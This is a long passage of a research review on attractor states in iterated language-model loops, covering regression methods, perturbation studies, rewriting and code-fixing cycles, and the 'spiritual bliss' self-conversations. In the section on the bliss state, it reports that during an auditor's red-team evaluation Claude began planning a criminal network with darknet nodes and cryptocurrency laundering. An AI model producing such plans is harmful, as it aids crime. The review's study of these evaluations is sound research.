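With enough different starting points, a simple regression can estimate where an attractor lies and how strongly it attracts. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, used one on chains of 50 steps in which a model received a text, rewrote or continued it, and passed on the result. They scored each text for properties such as positivity and length, then fitted a straight line:

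final value = I + s · initial value,

where s is the slope and I the intercept.

If a second chain started from the first chain's final text, the same line would predict its result. A value that the line leaves unchanged satisfies x = I + s·x, so

position = I/(1 − s).

Each chain multiplies the distance from this point by s. If s is between −1 and 1, repeated chains converge on the point. Perez and colleagues define the attractor's strength as 1 − s. At a strength of 0, a chain preserves initial differences in full, and at a strength of 1, a single chain removes them.

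Suppose the property is reading difficulty, measured in years of schooling. Three texts start at 6, 10 and 18 years and end at 11, 12 and 14. The slope is (14 − 11)/(18 − 6) = 0.25 and the intercept is 11 − 0.25·6 = 9.5. The attractor is at 9.5/(1 − 0.25), or about 12.7 years, and its strength is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The hardest text started about 5.3 years above the attractor and ended about 1.3 years above it, a quarter of the original distance.

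This strength is measured over a whole chain. If every step followed the same linear rule, a slope of 0.25 over 50 steps would mean a slope of about 0.973 per step, so each step would remove less than 3 percent of the remaining distance. The strengths of a 10-step chain and a 50-step chain are therefore not comparable. To check the method, Perez and colleagues estimated positions from the first 10 steps and judged by eye that these estimates agreed with the outputs after 50 steps.

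One straight line also cannot represent two attractors. Suppose starting values are spread evenly from −2 to 2, with negative ones ending at −1 and positive ones at 1. The fitted slope is 0.75, which gives an attractor at 0 with a strength of 0.25, but 0 is actually the boundary between the two attractors, and runs move away from it. Perez and colleagues' positivity scores ended in two groups for two of the models, so a single position describes those chains poorly. Plotting final values against initial values would reveal the problem.

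### Noise that looks like attraction

Random error in the initial measurement lowers the slope. The usual formula, which *Reflection on modern methods* gives for medical data, is

observed slope = ρ · true slope, with ρ = V/(V + E),

where V is the variance of the true values and E the variance of the error. The ratio ρ is the reliability of the measurement. The formula assumes that the errors are independent of the true values and, as *Regression dilution bias* adds, of the errors in the final measurement.

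Suppose a chain never changes the positivity of a text, so the true slope is 1 and there is no attractor. If the reliability of the positivity scores is 0.8, the observed slope is 0.8 and the apparent strength is 0.2. The apparent position is the average of the initial texts, because unusually high or low initial scores are partly due to error, and that error does not recur when the final texts are scored. Choosing texts with extreme scores doesn't remove the bias, since extreme scores tend to contain large errors. An experimenter can check for the bias by using starting texts from a source with a different average, because a false attractor of this kind will move with the average.

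This problem doesn't affect length, because a character count has no error. A positivity score, though computed exactly, can be a noisy measure of how positive a text is. If a few unusual words raised the score, a paraphrase may lower it without changing the tone.

An experimenter can correct the slope by measuring the same texts twice, independently. The correlation between the two sets of measurements estimates ρ, and dividing the observed slope by ρ recovers the true slope. If the observed slope is 0.6 and the correlation is 0.8, the corrected slope is 0.75, and the estimated strength of return falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Running the same scoring program twice on the same text doesn't help, because both scores contain the same error. For a conversation, the experimenter can instead generate two alternative replies from the same transcript and score each.

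The correction is more complicated when the regression includes other variables, such as the type of prompt. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* reports one set of simulations in which the bias stayed at 62.5 percent even as the reliability rose as high as 0.98.

Ecologists have had the same problem with animal populations. If crowding raises the death rate, dense populations shrink faster than sparse ones, so a regression of the logarithm of later density on that of earlier density has a slope below 1. According to *Estimation of Density-Dependent Mortality of Juvenile Bivalves in the Wadden Sea*, counting errors exaggerate this effect. The paper proposes fitting a model without crowding and working out how large the errors would have to be to produce the observed slope. *Negative density-dependent dispersal in tsetse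 (Glossina spp)* traced an apparent effect of density on the movement of tsetse flies to measurement error. Simulated flies whose movement did not depend on density showed the same apparent effect.

*Cross‐lags and the unbiased estimation of life‐history and demographic parameters* examines another bias, which arises in short series when each value is used first as an outcome and then as a predictor. This bias tends to pull the fitted slope for a random walk below 1, even without measurement error.

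Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, applied a similar regression to single conversations. At each turn they computed D, which measures how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1 reading the same conversation. They then fitted

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

and took a negative b as evidence of a restoring force. In the earlier notation, s = 1 + b.

If D were independent noise around a fixed average, a high value would tend to be followed by an average one, and b would be −1. Three of the six values that Dongre and colleagues report are between −0.96 and −1.05, so these fits are consistent with either a restoring force or independent noise. A fourth value, for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders of its goal, is −2.44. That makes s equal to −1.44, so according to the fitted line, each deviation would change sign and grow, and the conversation would move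 away from the estimated equilibrium.

The reminders are more informative because they are deliberate disturbances. In simulated customer-service conversations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average D by 6 to 12 percent. For some models drift then resumed, as we would expect if the old level were a stable equilibrium. A lasting reduction would suggest that the reminder, which stays in the transcript, had moved the equilibrium.

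### How much text moves a settled loop

Kaplanski's study is mainly a perturbation experiment. In the central version, gpt-4o-mini continued a text for 30 steps (0 to 29) under the append rule, and the software kept only the last 12,000 characters. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted between 20 and 400 tokens of on-topic text. Each size, or dose, had 200 runs from 50 openings in five families of prompts. A run counted as "switched" if it and its undisturbed partner ended in different clusters among the twelve.

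Undisturbed partners ended in different clusters in 34.7 percent of 600 comparisons. The net effect below is the switching rate minus this floor.

| Tokens inserted | Switched | Net effect, percentage points | Changed cluster at insertion and still in the new one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 | 7.0% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 | 9.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 | 13.0% |
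| 300 | 65.5% | 30.8 | 14.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 | 16.0% |

About 40 tokens, or two sentences, were enough for half of the runs to switch. But about a third of the runs would have ended differently anyway, so the two sentences did not cause all of these switches. The net effect never exceeded 32 percentage points. The 40-token estimate is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the five families of prompts responded differently.

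Most runs that switched clusters did not stay in the new one. At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster at insertion. By the end, 32 of those were still in the new cluster, 13 had returned to the original one and 24 were in a different cluster altogether.

Switching clusters may not mean leaving a basin. Kaplanski applied HDBSCAN, a method that groups points by density, to runs of this loop and found only two large groups, where k-means had made twelve. Moving between two of the twelve could therefore be movement within one region. The share of runs that stayed in their new cluster after 400 tokens was 10 percent with four k-means clusters, 16 percent with twelve, and 39.5 percent with HDBSCAN.

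In a pilot with 50 runs per condition, on-topic text switched 54 percent of runs, compared with 24 and 18 percent for two kinds of off-topic text. Both off-topic rates are below the main experiment's 35 percent floor. This suggests that the pilot had a lower floor, so it isn't safe to apply one experiment's floor to another.

In dialogue loops, adding 20 tokens of off-topic text switched 70 percent of runs, and adding 400 tokens switched 58 percent. Kaplanski concludes that these loops are easy to redirect. But if many runs would count as switched even without added text, the rate would also be high and would not rise with the amount added.

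In dialogue loops, off-topic text switched 78 percent of runs when inserted at step 15 and 52 percent when inserted at step 25. Kaplanski suggests that the runs had settled more firmly into their basins by step 25. The runs disturbed at step 25 also had only four more steps in which to move apart, so a fair comparison would follow every run for the same number of steps after the insertion.

Kaplanski repeated some of the pilots on gpt-4.1-nano, another model from the same company, and found the same broad pattern. The 35 percent floor and the detailed dose measurements come only from gpt-4o-mini.

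### Clipped and full memory

Kaplanski repeated the main experiment but kept the whole transcript, and the effects of the disturbances seemed to last longer. At 400 tokens, 29 percent of runs changed cluster and were still in the new one at the end, compared with 16 percent under clipping. At 1,500 tokens, 51 percent did. A looser measure counts every run that changed cluster and ended outside its original one. By that measure, the figures were 53 percent at 400 tokens and 79 percent at 1,500.

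According to Kaplanski, clipping deletes the inserted text, and the loop then drifts back to its usual pattern. That would be forgetting, which can look like attraction. Suppose a model's replies don't depend on the transcript, and an observer tracks the average embedding of the last 20 texts. One odd text shifts this average for 20 steps. Once that text is no longer among the last 20, the average returns to normal without any attraction.

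Timing can help distinguish forgetting from attraction. A return caused by forgetting starts when the inserted text leaves the context window, whereas attraction should start to reduce the text's effect while the model can still read it. The experimenter can also delete the text from some copies of the conversation. If only those copies return, recovery depends on the loop's memory limit, and a longer window would delay or prevent it.

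Kaplanski's own figures probably don't result from the inserted text dropping out of the context window, though. He estimates that the text disappears within 10 to 15 steps, but replies of about 600 characters take 20 steps to fill a 12,000-character window. The runs ended 14 steps after the insertion, when the newer replies took up only about 8,400 characters. A 400-token insertion, about 1,600 characters long, would therefore still have been entirely within the window.

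The counts support the same conclusion. When 400 tokens were inserted, 34.5 percent of clipped runs and 68 percent of full-memory runs changed cluster at insertion, before the transcript was long enough for clipping to begin. Of the runs that changed cluster, 46 percent of the clipped ones and about 43 percent of the full-memory ones were still in the new cluster at the end. So most of the difference between the two experiments was already present at insertion. Different cluster boundaries are one possible cause. Kaplanski ran the higher doses only with full memory, so those runs cannot settle the question.

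The full-memory runs offer some evidence of real return. After 400 tokens, about 22 percent of the runs that had changed cluster ended in their original cluster, with the inserted text still in the transcript. Some would have ended there by chance, and estimating how many requires knowing how often unrelated runs end in the same cluster.

### Replacing the state and showing the text

Under the replace rule, new text that the experimenter substitutes for the output becomes the entire state, so it is a new starting point rather than a disturbance, although it seemed to switch almost every run. Kaplanski therefore compared substitution with showing the model the text while it wrote one reply, then removing the text and keeping the reply. Each percentage below comes from 50 runs.

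| Loop | Tokens | Text takes the place of the output | Text shown for one reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, append | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Continue, append | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase, replace | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrase, replace | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, replace | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, replace | 200 | 92% | 12% |

We can still treat the high rates under the replace rule as results from a test of varied starts. Runs that restarted from a different text nearly always ended in a different cluster, so these loops do not have one attractor that draws in every text. They could have many separate attractors, or they could tend to preserve whatever text they receive.

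The lower rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often each loop's independent runs disagree when undisturbed. Kaplanski lists undisturbed runs at 0 percent in these experiments, but that can't be the rate of disagreement between independent runs, because the list includes the append loop, whose independent runs disagreed 35 percent of the time. Compared with that 35 percent, showing on-topic text to the append loop had no clear effect. For the replace loops, rates of 12 to 32 percent could mean a small effect or none.

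### A gap that shrank in longer runs

At high doses, the share of full-memory runs still in their new cluster at the end oddly fell and then rose as the dose increased. It was 51 percent after 1,500 tokens, 31 percent after 2,000 and 40 percent after 3,000, counting only the runs that Kaplanski later extended. The share at 2,000 tokens was 14.3 percentage points below the average of the other two, with a 95 percent interval from 3.4 to 26.9. Some doses seemed to push runs into less stable regions than others did.

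Kaplanski then continued the runs from step 29 to step 79, keeping the original clusters. The gap shrank by 73 percent, to 3.9 points, and the interval included zero. The simplest reading is that 14 steps of follow-up were too few, but he designed this analysis after seeing the gap, so it needs repeating on new runs.

Part of the original gap also came from how it was measured. Kaplanski recorded each run's "new cluster" at the point of insertion, using the last 4,000 characters of text. A 1,500-token insertion is about 6,000 characters, so the cluster described only the inserted text and none of the model's response to it. Recording the new cluster three steps later cut the gap by about half.

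He also added the looser measure of persistence, which counts ending anywhere outside the original cluster, only after seeing the odd pattern. He discloses this and reports both measures. The question behind the looser measure is reasonable, but the finding that it first passes 50 percent at a dose of 400 tokens is exploratory.

### Standards in ecology and neuroscience

Ecologists face a similar problem when a lake or reef seems to have two alternative stable states. Joseph Connell and Wayne Sousa argued in 1983 that observation must cover at least one full turnover of the organisms, since long-lived individuals can survive in a place where they would never replace themselves. Both states must also be possible in the same physical environment without continued intervention. In a conversation with a fixed context window, one turnover is complete when new text has replaced the whole window.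 Kaplanski's clipped loops ran for 14 steps after the insertion, but a full turnover would have taken 20.

When experiments are impractical, ecologists sometimes combine several imperfect tests. *Direct evidence that density-dependent regulation underpins the temporal stability of abundant species* applied five tests to more than 30 years of data on fish numbers, using each conservatively because the size of the sampling error was unknown.

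In 2019, Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues used light to disrupt brain activity in mice that were remembering which way to move. The activity usually went back towards the endpoint for the planned direction. Occasionally it switched to the endpoint for the other direction, and the mouse then tended to make the wrong movement. This link to behaviour shows that the two endpoints aren't just a product of how the researchers grouped their measurements. Kaplanski suggests measuring comparable outcomes for coding agents, such as which files an agent edits and which tests its code passes.

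## Loops in which a model rewrites its own text

Rewriting loops usually follow the replace rule. Software gives a model a text and a fixed instruction, such as to paraphrase it, then feeds only the result back with the same instruction. Because the latest text is the whole state, an experimenter can tell whether the loop has returned to an earlier state by checking whether two texts are identical, without using embeddings or clusters.

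Under greedy decoding, an exact repeat means a permanent cycle, apart from numerical differences between machines. Under sampling, the loop can still leave.

### Paraphrases that alternate

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which eight models paraphrased 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. The researchers measured the edit distance between every pair of rounds, which is roughly the share of characters that must change to turn one text into the other. Texts from even-numbered rounds resembled each other, as did those from odd-numbered rounds. The periodicity score is 1 minus the average distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier. For six of the models, the English scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.86.

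This score alone does not identify a cycle, because a loop that has stopped changing scores 1. Neighbouring rounds differ more than rounds two apart, which is the evidence for alternation. The text also usually doesn't return to exactly the same wording, since a score of 0.80 leaves an average difference of 20 percent. In one example, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9, but the round 9 version included the word "simple", which was not in round 7.

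The alternation probably occurs because a paraphrase has to differ from its input. If a model strongly prefers a few wordings, the one that came before the input is a good candidate for the next paraphrase. When the prompt also included the previous paraphrase, so that the new one had to differ from two texts, the cycle lengthened to three steps. The length of the cycle therefore depends on the instruction as well as the model.

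The alternation persisted when the prompt for each round was chosen at random from four, and when four models took turns. Asking for more varied grammar lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.67. Higher temperatures made the texts less alike but did not remove the alternation before the output became nonsense.

However, the loop was more predictable than its sampling temperature of 0.6 suggests, because the model generated ten candidates each round and the software kept the most probable one. If the most probable paraphrase has a one-in-five chance of appearing in each draw, this procedure selects it in 89 percent of rounds (1 − 0.8^10). Picking one of the candidates at random weakened the cycle, so a loop with one draw per round should alternate less clearly.

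The researchers also disturbed the loop by altering 5 percent of the text after every round. The score was 0.77 without these edits, 0.73 with synonyms, 0.66 with insertions and deletions, and 0.62 with swapped words. Part of the drop may come directly from the edits, because two texts with separate changes to 5 percent of their characters can differ by 10 percent for that reason alone. Constant editing also tests how the loop behaves under noise. To test whether it recovers from a single disturbance, an experimenter would instead edit one text once and see whether the run returns to its old pair of wordings or settles on a new pair.

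These experiments support the claim that paraphrasing loops stay in a two-step pattern for at least 15 rounds. They do not show that loops with different starting sentences converge, since sentences on different subjects keep their own meanings. Starting several loops from different wordings of the same sentence would test whether they converge.

### Polishing until nothing changes

A model asked to improve a text, unlike one asked to paraphrase it, is free to return it unchanged. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. At temperature 0, every abstract reached a round in which the model changed nothing, after 2.6 revisions on average. At the default temperature, 94 percent did, after 4.7 revisions on average.

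Some abstracts that came back unchanged from one revision were altered by a later one. The tenth revision still altered 44 percent of the abstracts at the default temperature and 8 percent at temperature 0. The 8 percent were four abstracts that had already come back unchanged from an earlier revision, so a deterministic rule could not have altered them. Numerical differences between calls to the model could explain these changes.

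At the default temperature, the average edit shrank by about 60 percent per revision towards a floor of 0.7 percent of the text. Wu and colleagues interpret this curve as relaxation towards an equilibrium. But the average would also fall by 60 percent per revision if each abstract received edits of constant size until it abruptly stopped changing, and 60 percent of the abstracts still changing stopped at each revision. Curves for individual abstracts would distinguish gradual shrinking from abrupt stopping.

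At temperature 0, the first revision changed about 6 percent of the characters and later ones changed less, so the abstracts ended close to where they began. A model that leaves any competent abstract alone behaves much like the rule x(t+1) = x(t), under which every state is a fixed point and none attracts the others. The experiment is evidence that abstracts stay near their starting point. Testing for attraction would require starting from several drafts of the same abstract, including bad ones, and checking whether the final versions are more alike than the drafts were.

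### Which properties of a text converge

Texts on different subjects can still become alike in tone or length. Perez and colleagues ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each, with five chains for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 human-written texts. The instructions were to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

Toxicity scores, which measure rude or disrespectful language, quickly converged to a narrow peak near zero and had the strongest estimated attractors. Positivity scores kept much of their initial distribution under rephrasing but changed more under the freer instructions. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and longer with Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini. Across all properties, attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it.

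A high strength in the regression means that the final value hardly depends on the initial one, but the chains may still end far apart. If final positivity scores were random numbers between −1 and 1, unrelated to the starting text, the fitted slope would be 0 and the strength would be 1. Instructions to continue a text are especially likely to give a high strength without convergence, because each model receives only the previous output and the original soon disappears. A claim of convergence therefore needs a narrow spread of final values as well as a high strength.

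Toxicity meets both conditions, although its score cannot fall below zero and most ordinary prose scores close to zero. Low toxicity is a large region that includes many different texts, as "polite English prose" does, so a low score is little help in predicting what a text will contain. Training does seem to contribute, since attraction in toxicity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions.

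Perez and colleagues found that their ten-step estimates agreed with the outputs at step 50. This is evidence of staying, because a steady trend would have carried the values well past the estimated positions. For toxicity, the chains also support the claims that runs end up alike and that they do so from different starts. They give some evidence of return after a disturbance too, because disturbing such a chain amounts to starting it from a new text.

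### One sentence, fifty rewrites

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* compares two loops, each run once for 50 steps with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Both began with the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In the first loop, the instruction was to make the wording slightly more natural, and the paper classifies this loop as contractive. In the second, the instruction was to write a one-sentence summary and then an abstract negation of its main idea. The paper classifies this loop as exploratory, with no attractor.

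The paper defines an attractor as the centre of a cluster of consecutive, similar texts, and stationary noise can meet that definition. Suppose a model rewrites the original sentence 50 separate times without seeing its earlier rewrites. Suppose also that each rewrite's embedding has length 1 and consists of a shared part of length 0.95 and a remainder at right angles to it that varies independently between rewrites. Any two rewrites then have a similarity of about 0.90, and each has a similarity of about 0.95 to the centre. The paper's strictest setting requires at least 0.8 between neighbours and more than 0.9 to the centre. If these similarities are used as the calibrated scores, the 50 rewrites form one cluster with an "attractor", even though they do not converge. Generating such rewrites would take little compute and would provide a control for the real loop.

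The contractive loop had five clusters at a permitted radius of 0.1, two at 0.2 and one at 0.3. The paper treats this as the same pattern seen at different resolutions, but its conclusion changes with the radius. A contractive run must eventually remain in one cluster. At radius 0.1, the last cluster covers steps 30 to 47, so the run left it before the end. At radius 0.3, the only cluster includes the opening sentence, so the run never approached it from outside. At radius 0.2, the run entered a late cluster at step 21 and remained in it to step 50, but the method set aside 9 of those 30 texts as outliers.

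The wording kept changing. None of the published sentences repeats another exactly, and the similarity between consecutive sentences stayed between 0.82 and 0.95. The sentence grew from 11 words to 27. From step 20 on, nearly every version included the claim that music works through shared emotions, which is not in the original.

The paper is wrong to describe movement in the exploratory loop as unbounded, because every embedding has length 1 and two such vectors can be at most 2 apart. Consecutive texts were about 1.0 apart, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5.

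The exploratory loop also contains a cycle that the clustering method could not find. From step 20 to step 50, every even-numbered sentence presents reality or truth as fluid, subjective or chaotic, and every odd-numbered sentence presents it as fixed, objective or ordered. The method requires neighbouring texts to be similar, so it cannot form a cluster from alternate steps. The instruction to negate explains the alternation but only partly explains the subject. By step 3 the run had moved from music to abstract philosophy, where it stayed to the end. This loop was classified as having no attractor, but it has a candidate for one. Each loop was run only once, from one sentence, so neither supports more than the claim that the text stayed where it settled.

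### Programs that change back

Short computer programs suit these experiments because exact repeats can occur even at high temperatures. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to keep producing variants of a program that steers an agent around a grid. They ran 150 chains of 300 steps at temperature 1, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 71 percent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 distinct programs. In one published example, the chain spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs.

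For comparison, Gurkan and colleagues replaced randomly chosen parts of the same programs with random code. Those chains averaged about 270 distinct programs, so the small programming language does not explain the model's repeats. But the random changes were probably larger than the changes many of the prompts requested. When the prompt asked for "a small mutation", 30 chains averaged 52 distinct programs but only 1.7 distinct arrangements of the control structure. A model that keeps swapping "left" for "right" is following that instruction, so random edits of the same size would be a closer comparison.

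The number of distinct programs depended heavily on both the prompt's wording and the model. A prompt asking for "exploratory modifications" produced an average of 269. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301, while Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6. These counts measure how long a chain stays among a few programs, but not whether chains from different starting programs reach the same ones.

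*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) studied a task closer to the work of coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly looked for bugs in C++ programs without seeing earlier versions or running any code. Each model either rewrote the whole file or replaced one passage at a time. Under greedy decoding, Gemini fell into cycles more often when it replaced single passages. In one case it changed a calculation from l − k + 1 to l − k, then changed it back at the next step, each time explaining why the existing version was wrong. Because each output in this set-up depended only on the current program, a return to an earlier version establishes a permanent cycle, but it does not show that other programs are drawn into that cycle.

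Some of the fixed points came from the software. When the model tried to replace a passage that was not in the program, the software left the program unchanged. The model then received the same input and proposed the same edit again. Someone who recorded only the program might conclude that the model had found no more bugs.

Whether the current program works is a poor summary of the state of such a loop. When Gemini started from correct programs and replaced single passages, 29.3 percent of its steps from a working program broke it, and 6.2 percent from a broken program repaired it. At constant rates, the share of working programs would settle at 0.062/(0.062 + 0.293), or 17 percent. When the loops started from incorrect programs, the rates were 26.1 and 2.3 percent, so the share would settle at 8 percent. The difference suggests that the next step depends on more than whether the current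 program works.

### Repeated drafts despite exact feedback

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* studied revision loops in which a program listed every remaining error after each draft. Nineteen models attempted three kinds of writing tasks, with 480 tasks of each kind and up to eight revisions per task. Length tasks required an exact word count and certain phrases. Most lexical tasks required particular words in particular places. Compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited sentence length. Depending on the kind of task, 78.7 to 90.2 percent of failed runs repeated a complete draft.

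| Pattern in failed runs | Length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three drafts identical | 55.4% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Cycle of two to four drafts at the end | 13.6% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Some other repeat | 15.8% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| No repeat | 15.2% | 21.3% | 9.8% |
| Number of failed runs | 5,272 | 4,805 | 2,093 |

The percentages in the table exclude successful runs, which stopped as soon as a draft met every requirement. Of all 27,359 complete runs, 25 percent failed and ended with three identical drafts. The strongest models rarely failed, with average success rates of 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.0 percent for Claude Opus 5. The 12 models the researchers ran locally used greedy decoding, which makes exact repeats more likely.

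Three identical drafts are weak evidence of permanence. Of 144 selected failures continued for up to 32 revisions, 12 eventually succeeded, 113 did not, and 19 ran out of context. Failure usually persisted, but a run can keep failing while producing new drafts.

Unlike the other rewriting loops, these kept earlier drafts and feedback in the conversation, so the state changed even when the draft repeated. To test the effect of this history, the researchers deleted it from some copies of a run that had begun to repeat itself, leaving the current draft and feedback. On selected length tasks, deleting the history increased the share of runs that produced a new draft at the next step by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B, which indicates that the earlier transcript helped keep these runs repeating.

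Deletion had the opposite effect in some other combinations of model and task. One reason is that a run may repeat its initial draft at the first revision. Deleting the history then recreates the prompt that produced the repeat, and in 199 of 209 such cases the model wrote the same draft again. In one set of tasks, deletion lowered Qwen3 14B's rate of escape by 32 points, but raised it by 13 points once the researchers excluded these cases.

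Writing a new draft did not always end the repetition. In 40 of the 60 GLM runs in a pilot, the model wrote a new draft immediately after losing its history. In 36 of the 60, it later repeated an earlier draft, so it must have done both in at least 16 runs. In those runs, the model may have returned to the draft it was repeating before the disturbance, but it may instead have repeated a different one.

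## Conversations between copies of a model

In a rewriting loop, the model follows an instruction at every step. Two copies of a chat model talking without a task have to find their own subject, so we can learn more about the model and the set-up from a pattern that recurs across many such conversations. For the May 2025 system card that reports its tests of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them openings such as "You have complete freedom".

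### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness. Many of these included Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or blank space that stood for silence. Anthropic called the pattern a "remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state" and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

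Anthropic reported that 90 to 100 percent of the conversations explored consciousness, but wrote only that "most" went on to reach the bliss state. Later accounts often apply the first figure to the bliss state. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* says that about 100 percent of open-ended conversations reach it, and Ko and Geiping say more than 90 percent do.

Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" occurred in all of them, on average 96 times. "Eternal" occurred in 99.5 percent and averaged 54 uses, and "dance" occurred in 99 percent and averaged 60. These last two words are better evidence of the later stage because they are rarely needed in a philosophical discussion of consciousness. But totals for a whole transcript don't show when the words appeared or whether the conversation stayed on the theme. Averages can also be misleading.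 The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses.

The state also appeared in automated safety evaluations, where Claude had a specific task or role, in some cases a harmful one. About 13 percent of these interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one, where an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, Claude began by planning a criminal network with darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering, and ended by writing lines in the style of a Zen text. These evaluations are Anthropic's best evidence that runs reach the state from different starting points, because the free conversations all began with similar invitations.

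The rates in the two settings were very different. If the chance per turn is constant, 13 percent in 50 turns works out to about 0.28 percent per turn, while more than half of conversations within 30 turns requires at least 2.3 percent. In the evaluations, Claude had both a task and a different kind of partner, and the figures don't show which difference mattered more.

When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before any spiritual language, emoji or silence. The bliss state is therefore a finding about Claude Opus 4 when it must keep replying. Anthropic did not report interrupting a blissful conversation to see whether the copies would return to that state. The system card supports the claim that runs end up alike and gives some support to the claim that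 they do so from different starts. It leaves open how long runs stay in the bliss state and whether they return to it after a disturbance.

### A theme that changed with each generation

In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared several of its models. It again ran 200 conversations per model, each 30 turns long, this time with variants of the sentence "You may act freely in this open-ended context", and classified each conversation's dominant topic and ending.

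| Model | Most common topic | Common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Cosmic affirmations and symbols (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about failing to end the conversation (55%) |

Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 percent of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly discussed the conversation itself. The blissful ending no longer occurred from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

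Shares from the two cards are not directly comparable, because a conversation can explore consciousness without having it as the dominant topic. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a web page that summarises the later card, reports that consciousness was the dominant topic in about 35 percent of Opus 4's conversations. The same model had explored the subject in at least 90 percent of its 2025 conversations.

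By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer had a separate section on self-conversation, although the experiment had continued up to that model, according to *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026). Korpman argues that the experiment covers only one of the settings in which spiritual behaviour can appear. Opus 4.5 showed this behaviour in 5 percent of conversations between two copies, but in 98 percent of monologues by a single copy. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar increase in monologues. The monologue rate fell to 12.5 percent in Opus 4.7 and 3.5 percent in Opus 4.8, though other kinds of monologue could still bring out the behaviour.

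If these rates hold up, Opus 4.5 still reaches the blissful ending, but under a different update rule. Kaplanski's perturbation experiments led to a similar conclusion, that stability depends on the combination of model and rule. A claim that Opus 4.5 has no bliss attractor should therefore specify "in dialogue."

### Three explanations and how to separate them

The first explanation is amplification. Ko and Geiping summarise a version, published by the blogger Scott Alexander in 2025, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger form of its partner's positive tone and the effect compounds. If warmth grew by 10 percent a turn, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns. The same process could strengthen a negative tone, and a small difference at the start would decide the direction. If amplification is the explanation, a slightly gloomy opening should therefore lead to deeper gloom.

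Another explanation is that developers never fully specified the Assistant character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. The blogger nostalgebraist argued this in a 2025 essay that Ko and Geiping cite. The gaps are particularly large when the Assistant has nobody to assist. If this explanation is right, giving the model a detailed character in the system prompt should remove the usual theme, even if nothing else about the experiment changes.

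The dialogue format may also be responsible. Two copies that have run out of things to say still have to reply, and each farewell prompts another. This explanation predicts that every model will eventually produce empty or repetitive exchanges, but not what those exchanges will be about.

| Change to the experiment | Amplification predicts | An underspecified character predicts | The dialogue format predicts |
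|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with a slightly gloomy exchange | Deeper gloom | The usual theme | Repetition in some tone or other |
| Give both copies a detailed character but no task | That character's habits, exaggerated | A different theme | Repetition in character |
| Supply a fresh question every few turns | Rising intensity on each question | The usual theme, but weaker | No repetitive ending |

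Nobody appears to have run all three tests on the same model, but some indirect evidence exists. The early exits at turn seven fit the format explanation. They also fit amplification, because seven turns leave little time for anything to compound.

In a more useful experiment, Anthropic replaced the second model with a user who sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", over and over. For about seven turns the model remarked on the pattern. It then started a diversion, such as a serial story, and made it more and more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, before its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". A user who only writes "hi" can't answer warmth with more warmth, so escalation doesn't require two models that flatter each other. The model could still read its own earlier replies, though, and may have been amplifying those.

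Ko and Geiping's debates are evidence against amplification as a general rule. After every turn, the researchers asked each model how much it agreed with statements about the topic. When the models were not assigned sides, they settled at different levels of agreement, and their opinions did not simply become more extreme.

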